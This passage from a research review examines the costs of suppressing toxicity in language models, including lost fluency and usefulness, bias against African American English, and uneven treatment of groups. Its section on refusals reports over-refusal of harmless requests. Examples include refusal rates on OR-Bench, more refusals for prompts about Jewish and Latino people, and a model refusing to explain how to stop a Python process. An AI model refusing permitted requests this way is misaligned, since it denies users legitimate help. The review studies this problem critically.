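The researchers then corrected the bound with 38,961 unrated provocative queries. They used a classifier to estimate how much more common each ordinary query would be among the provocative ones. They resampled the ordinary queries in those proportions, calculated a new bound and widened it to allow for errors in the classifier. The measured median was below the corrected bound of 0.0154, but the bound was almost 19 times the median. The correction requires ordinary queries that resemble the provocative ones, and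 it assumes that the same query leads to the same distribution of toxicity in both settings. A median is much easier to bound than CVaR, so correcting a tail bound this way would probably need far more data.

The online method needs no such assumption, but it needs a rating of the accepted responses after every round. A classifier can supply one immediately, but the guarantee then applies only to the classifier's ratings, not to people's. Human ratings would arrive late and for only a small sample of outputs, and the theorem covers neither delayed nor missing ratings. The guarantee also applies to the whole sequence of past outputs, so harmful responses can come in bursts. Over 10,000 outputs with β = 0.85, a target of 0.1 permits 150 consecutive responses with the maximum rating if all the others are rated 0.

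The fixed method also limits an average over prompts, not the risk for each prompt. A CVaR of 0.25 at β = 0.9 allows the worst possible response to 2.5% of prompts. If these all concerned one religion or ethnic group, anyone who asked about that group could receive abuse every time, and the system would still meet its target.

Both methods count an abstention as a loss of 0. *IntroConformal* (2026), which calibrates a filter for factual errors, describes this as a convention of selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer. In the example with the random scorer and a limit of 32 candidates, 60% of prompts receive no answer, and 5% of the answers are toxic, the same rate as in the base model. CVaR over all prompts still falls from 0.50 to 0.20, because only 2% of prompts now receive a toxic answer. Over the answered prompts alone, it would remain 0.50. Calibrating on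 answered prompts alone would avoid this misleading drop, but a stricter cut-off could then raise the measured risk by removing mostly harmless answers, and the simple search for the loosest safe cut-off would no longer be valid.

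## What suppression costs in fluency, helpfulness and coverage

An intervention can meet its toxicity target and still make a model worse. The model's text can become less fluent or less varied, its answers can become less useful, and it can serve some groups of people worse than others. Researchers have a standard measure for each of these problems, but every measure misses some cases.

| Cost | Usual measure | What can go unnoticed |
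|---|---|---|
| Less fluent text | Perplexity | Dull or repetitive text, which is easy to predict |
| Less varied text | Share of distinct words and word pairs | Gibberish, which hardly ever repeats itself |
| Less useful answers | Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU | Refusals and evasive answers to open questions |
| Worse service to some groups | Average loss on text by or about each group | A topic that has almost vanished from the output |

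Saglam and Kalogerias nearly halved GPT-2 Large's perplexity by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1, but few readers would say that this nearly greedy sampling made the text twice as good.

Some methods reduce the diversity of outputs for little benefit. *UniDetox* (2025) tested a safety instruction placed before the prompt. The instruction reduced toxicity slightly on OPT-6.7B and failed on the other models, but it made the output much less diverse. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that adding a difference in means to the activations reduced diversity on Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, while its own method kept diversity close to the original on all four models tested.

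### The 2021 studies of dialect and identity

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and a filter that returned the least toxic of ten outputs. The researchers measured how well the modified model predicted harmless tweets under every method except the filter. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Others contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

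PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger settings widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. Under the strongest GeDi setting plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. Part of the increase in perplexity probably comes from applying methods trained on website comments to tweets. But both dialects came from Twitter, so this alone does not explain why perplexity rose more on African American English.

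Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of unmodified GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of the crowdworkers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and only the retrained model kept its fluency. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often on those prompts as on prompts in White-Aligned English.

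Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. The names of minority groups are also common in toxic comments, because much abuse targets minorities. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews other evidence of this. In one study, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. In another, a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

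In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues ran a larger study at DeepMind on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained new versions of it on web documents with low Perspective scores, applied PPLM, and used an output filter. The filter sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The table gives toxicity probability with 25 continuations per prompt.

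| Method | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training on the least toxic 22% of documents | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three together | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but they increasingly disagreed with the high scores that remained. After strong interventions, they judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless. One text with a score of 0.90 described a Belgian-style ale. This share is only a very rough estimate for the strongest combination of interventions, because just three of its rated samples scored above 0.75.

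We should expect such disagreement even if the scorer stays equally accurate. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5% of outputs are toxic, 81% of its flags are correct. If an intervention reduces the toxic share to 0.2%, only 14% are correct. Lowering the score further will then mostly remove harmless text.

Much of that harmless text concerns minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2% after the strictest filtering of the training data. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and considered 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

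The raters noticed almost no loss of quality, finding 97 to 98% of the text comprehensible whichever method produced it. Yet the strictest training filter raised the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on the least toxic documents from 2.30 to 2.47, a 19% increase in perplexity. It also cut accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long context, from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of an unfiltered model less than a third of the size. Human ratings of short passages can therefore miss a substantial loss of ability.

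Welbl and colleagues also found that filtering the training data worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. The loss on African American English was already higher than on White-Aligned English, at 5.53 compared with 4.77, and it also rose more. These results come from retrained models, so they are only indirect evidence about interventions during generation, but Xu and colleagues found similar damage from PPLM and GeDi, which do intervene during generation.

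Part of the apparent difference between dialects comes from the scorer. With tweets as prompts, the strictest training filter lowered toxicity probability from 0.72 to 0.22 for African American English and from 0.59 to 0.14 for White-Aligned English, which suggests a gap remained. But human raters found no clear gap in the filtered model's continuations, giving them average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores.

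### How a small loss can hide a missing topic

Welbl and colleagues calculated that a filter returning the least toxic of four samples raised the loss per token by at most 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the group. They warn against relying on this result, although the increase looks small and similar across groups.

Suppose a filter accepts every approved text and accepts the others with a small probability ε. Rescaling can only raise the probability of what remains, so every text keeps at least ε times its original probability:

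p′(y) ≥ ε × p(y).

For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most −(log ε)/n. If the filter accepted text about women only once in 100 million tries, −log ε would be 18.4. Over 200 tokens, that is at most 0.092 per token, or a 10% increase in perplexity. The model would almost never mention women, yet its loss would rise no more than it did in the real experiment. A small gap between groups therefore does not rule out harm, although a large one is evidence of it. Counting how often each group or dialect appears in the output would be a more direct test.

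A limit on false alarms applies to the average over all safe responses. A value filter allowed to disturb 5% of safe responses could therefore disturb every one written in a dialect that makes up 1% of the total.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Language models have replaced many older toxicity classifiers, but the bias against African American English remains. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and 18 of them rated texts in African American English as more toxic than equivalent texts in standard English. The average gap was 0.091 points, much smaller than the 0.774-point gap for professional tone. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models, which many methods use to choose among responses, were about 4% less accurate on African American English.

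Filters can subject speakers of a dialect to more false alarms while giving them less protection. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated 4,616 prompts for image generators into five dialects of English. One text filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service missed harmful prompts that it caught in standard English.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had no safety measures. The uncensored version's answers to African American English speakers scored 11% higher on a reading-ease scale. The researchers interpret this as a stronger tendency by the model to adjust its style to the dialect. However, the comparison as described covers only responses to African American English, so the uncensored model may write more plainly for everyone.

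Interventions can also help with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters were more likely to continue African American English in standard English than in the dialect. Steering their activations in a dialect direction improved the match to the dialect about twice as much as the best alternative, and largely preserved fluency in standard English. The damage found in 2021 therefore depends on what the scorer or direction has learned, and is not inherent in editing a model's output.

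### Refusal of harmless requests

Chatbots can also suppress harmless text by refusing to answer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured this in 21 open models with four sets of prompts. One set, OR-Bench, contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The table shows how often five models refused harmless OR-Bench requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.

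| Model | Refused harmless requests | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03. A model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. But these models were trained differently. Within one system, a stricter threshold on a given classifier still reduces misses only by adding false alarms.

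Refusals were also more common for prompts about some groups. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. But Airavata-7B gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of harmful prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training has concentrated on the most prominent groups, though they cannot check this from the models' behaviour.

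The figures for refusals are more reliable than those for harmful answers. Two automated judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on how often it gave unsafe answers (0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, one judge labelled 0.11% of answers unsafe and the other 1.12%. A human check of 50 cases where the judges disagreed does not settle which judge is better, because it reportedly supported one in 47 cases and the other in 41, which is impossible if each case has one correct label.

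*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes needless refusals to training on harmful requests paired with refusals. Models trained this way learn to associate refusal with all the wording of those requests, including the harmless parts. Llama-2, for instance, refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a program.

Activation methods can trigger refusals by mistake too. In tests reported in *AlphaSteer* (2025), CAST, which switches steering fully on or off, failed every mathematics problem, apparently because it misclassified them as malicious prompts. Yet CAST did not lower MMLU scores when Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used it against toxicity on the larger Qwen model. Usefulness on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of usefulness on another. RADIANT's loss of informative answers on GPT-2 Large was milder, since the model still replied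 but gave less information.

### General ability under steering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi et al., 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that finds and adjusts features in a model's activations. The tool was used to steer two Llama models toward 14 goals, such as being funnier, more formal or more empathetic, while they answered 171 MMLU questions. None of the goals concerned toxicity. An automated judge rated the coherence of the answers out of 5.

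| Model and method | MMLU accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no steering | 64.1% | 4.57 |
| Llama-8B, instruction in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.63 |
| Llama-8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 |
| Llama-70B, no steering | 85.5% | 4.95 |
| Llama-70B, instruction in the prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 |
| Llama-70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the instruction did, but it greatly reduced accuracy. When steered to be "educational", Llama-8B answered 24.7% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing among four options. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found large losses across a broad set of goals, including imitating public figures. Steering averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting.

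However, the loss depends heavily on the method. On Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared two methods that use a decision boundary. One kept the MMLU score within about three points of the original at every steering strength. The other lowered it by 16 points when steering towards honesty, because the activations for many neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of the boundary and the method changed them unnecessarily. The same method did little harm when steering towards compassion. In the tests of gated steering, much of the damage also came from editing text that needed no correction.

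Standard knowledge tests can also miss changes in other behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that one kind of steering to reduce hallucination caused large shifts in the implicit bias and political views of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites evidence that steering for a harmless goal can weaken a model's resistance to hostile prompts.

### Comparing methods fairly

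Sprejer and colleagues tested only one strength, so a weaker setting might have kept much of the effect with less loss of quality. Most methods have a strength setting, and each value gives a different combination of toxicity and quality. Comparing methods fairly requires running each one at many strengths and plotting toxicity against a measure of quality, to see which is less toxic at equal quality or higher in quality at equal toxicity.

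Saglam and Kalogerias's results for GPT-2 Large show how testing a method at only one strength can mislead. They ran RAD, which uses a reward model to reweight possible next tokens, at three strengths, and most other methods at one.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| RAD, strength 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
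| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 |
| RAD, strength 75 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| RAD, strength 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 7.46 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 8.72 |

RAD at strength 100 is less toxic than TIDE but has higher perplexity, so that row alone doesn't show which method is better. The other two RAD rows show that TIDE is better on these measures. At nearly equal perplexity, TIDE is less toxic (0.156 against 0.209), and at nearly equal toxicity, its perplexity is lower (5.53 against 6.25). GeDi is worse than RAD at strength 100 on both measures. DeStein has the lowest toxicity, but determining whether it is better than RAD would require a stronger RAD setting or a weaker DeStein one.

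DExperts seems to be the least effective method, but it also hardly changed perplexity. Applying TIDE to a random 4% of prompts and leaving the rest alone would give the same average perplexity as DExperts, about 4.18, but an average toxicity of about 0.575, compared with 0.527 for DExperts. DExperts therefore removed roughly four times as much toxicity for the same rise in perplexity. The rise is so small that chance may have affected it, but the result suggests that DExperts needed a stronger setting, not that it was a poor method.

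Comparing methods by their best results within a fixed limit on quality loss is better than comparing them at arbitrary strengths, but it can still mislead. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by up to 5%. Within that limit, CAA ranked slightly above MERA on Gemma 2, with toxicity of 4.51% against 4.61%. But most people would prefer MERA, because it raised perplexity only from 14.81 to 14.87, while CAA raised it to 15.52. For this reason, they treat their full curves, drawn with strengths from 0 to 10, as the main result and the table as a summary.

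Curves for the whole population can still hide harm to one group, so evaluators should also plot a curve for each group. Xu and colleagues, for example, plotted the gap between dialects against GeDi's strength. A test at a single weak setting would not have shown how fast the gap grew as the strength increased.

### One norm or several

All these comparisons assume that everyone wants the same level of toxicity. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, published in July, tried to fit it to individual users. They took ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and estimated each person's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults, profanity and threats. For each kind, the sensitivity is

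s = Σ d(r) × t(r) / Σ d(r), with d(r) = 1 − rating/100,

where the sums run over the responses the person rated and t(r) is a response's Perspective score. If someone gives 10 to a response with an insult score of 0.4 and 90 to one with a score of 0.1, their sensitivity to insults is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37. With the ratings reversed, it is 0.13.

This measure is flawed because a person who hates insults but has only seen responses with scores up to 0.1 cannot get a sensitivity above 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that the profiles may partly reflect which responses people happened to see, as well as Perspective's own biases.

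The next experiment tested seven methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 prompts and three random seeds. A method succeeded if it brought the six toxicity scores of the model's response closer to those of the response the user had liked best.

| Method | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|
| Instruction and examples in the prompt | 47.4% |
| Steering activations | 34.6% |
| Penalising toxic next tokens | 33.6% |
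| Choosing among eight responses, simple distance | 31.2% |
| DExperts formula, with prompts in place of trained experts | 28.9% |
| Choosing among eight responses, distance adjusted for correlations | 28.5% |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 28.4% |

Diaconescu and colleagues checked whether the reductions matched each user's particular sensitivities. Adding instructions and examples, the best method overall, did little better than chance, as did prompt rewriting and the DExperts formula. These three methods mostly made the text milder for everyone. Activation steering, token penalties and choosing among responses were better targeted.

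The methods ranked differently again when compared on costs. The instruction method had the lowest MMLU accuracy, while the DExperts formula kept the most knowledge and had the lowest perplexity. Raising the token penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 improved the fit from 21% to 34% and raised perplexity only from 2.38 to 2.62, but at 15,000 the fit fell to 27% and perplexity rose to 7.49. Results also varied by group, with prompt rewriting making the fit worse for mixed-race users, though the groups were small.

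The case for one strict norm is that toxic text can harm people other than the reader. A user who enjoys racist jokes can share them, and abusers can exploit a permissive setting. A single norm is also easier to audit, and a threshold calibrated for it does not carry over to users' personal norms. An inferred user profile can be wrong, or can change the content of an answer as well as its tone. In one of the study's examples, a user sensitive to attacks on identity asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion. The unmodified model's answer focused on conflict, while the adjusted answer emphasized compassion and tolerance. Two people could get different accounts of a contested question without knowing it.

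The argument for adjustable norms is that no single norm is neutral. A norm reflects the judgement of whoever labelled the data, and research reviewed in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. Even with detailed instructions, Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure how to treat satire, reclaimed slurs, quotations of abuse and rudeness about Nazis. A strict norm suppresses such language, to the disadvantage of the people who use or discuss it most.

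Diaconescu and colleagues favour personal settings only within broader safety limits. Personal settings seem sensible for profanity and bluntness, which mainly affect the reader. They are much harder to justify for threats or attacks on a group, where the reader's tolerance is irrelevant. Letting users choose would also avoid guessing their preferences from a scorer that penalises some of them for their dialect.
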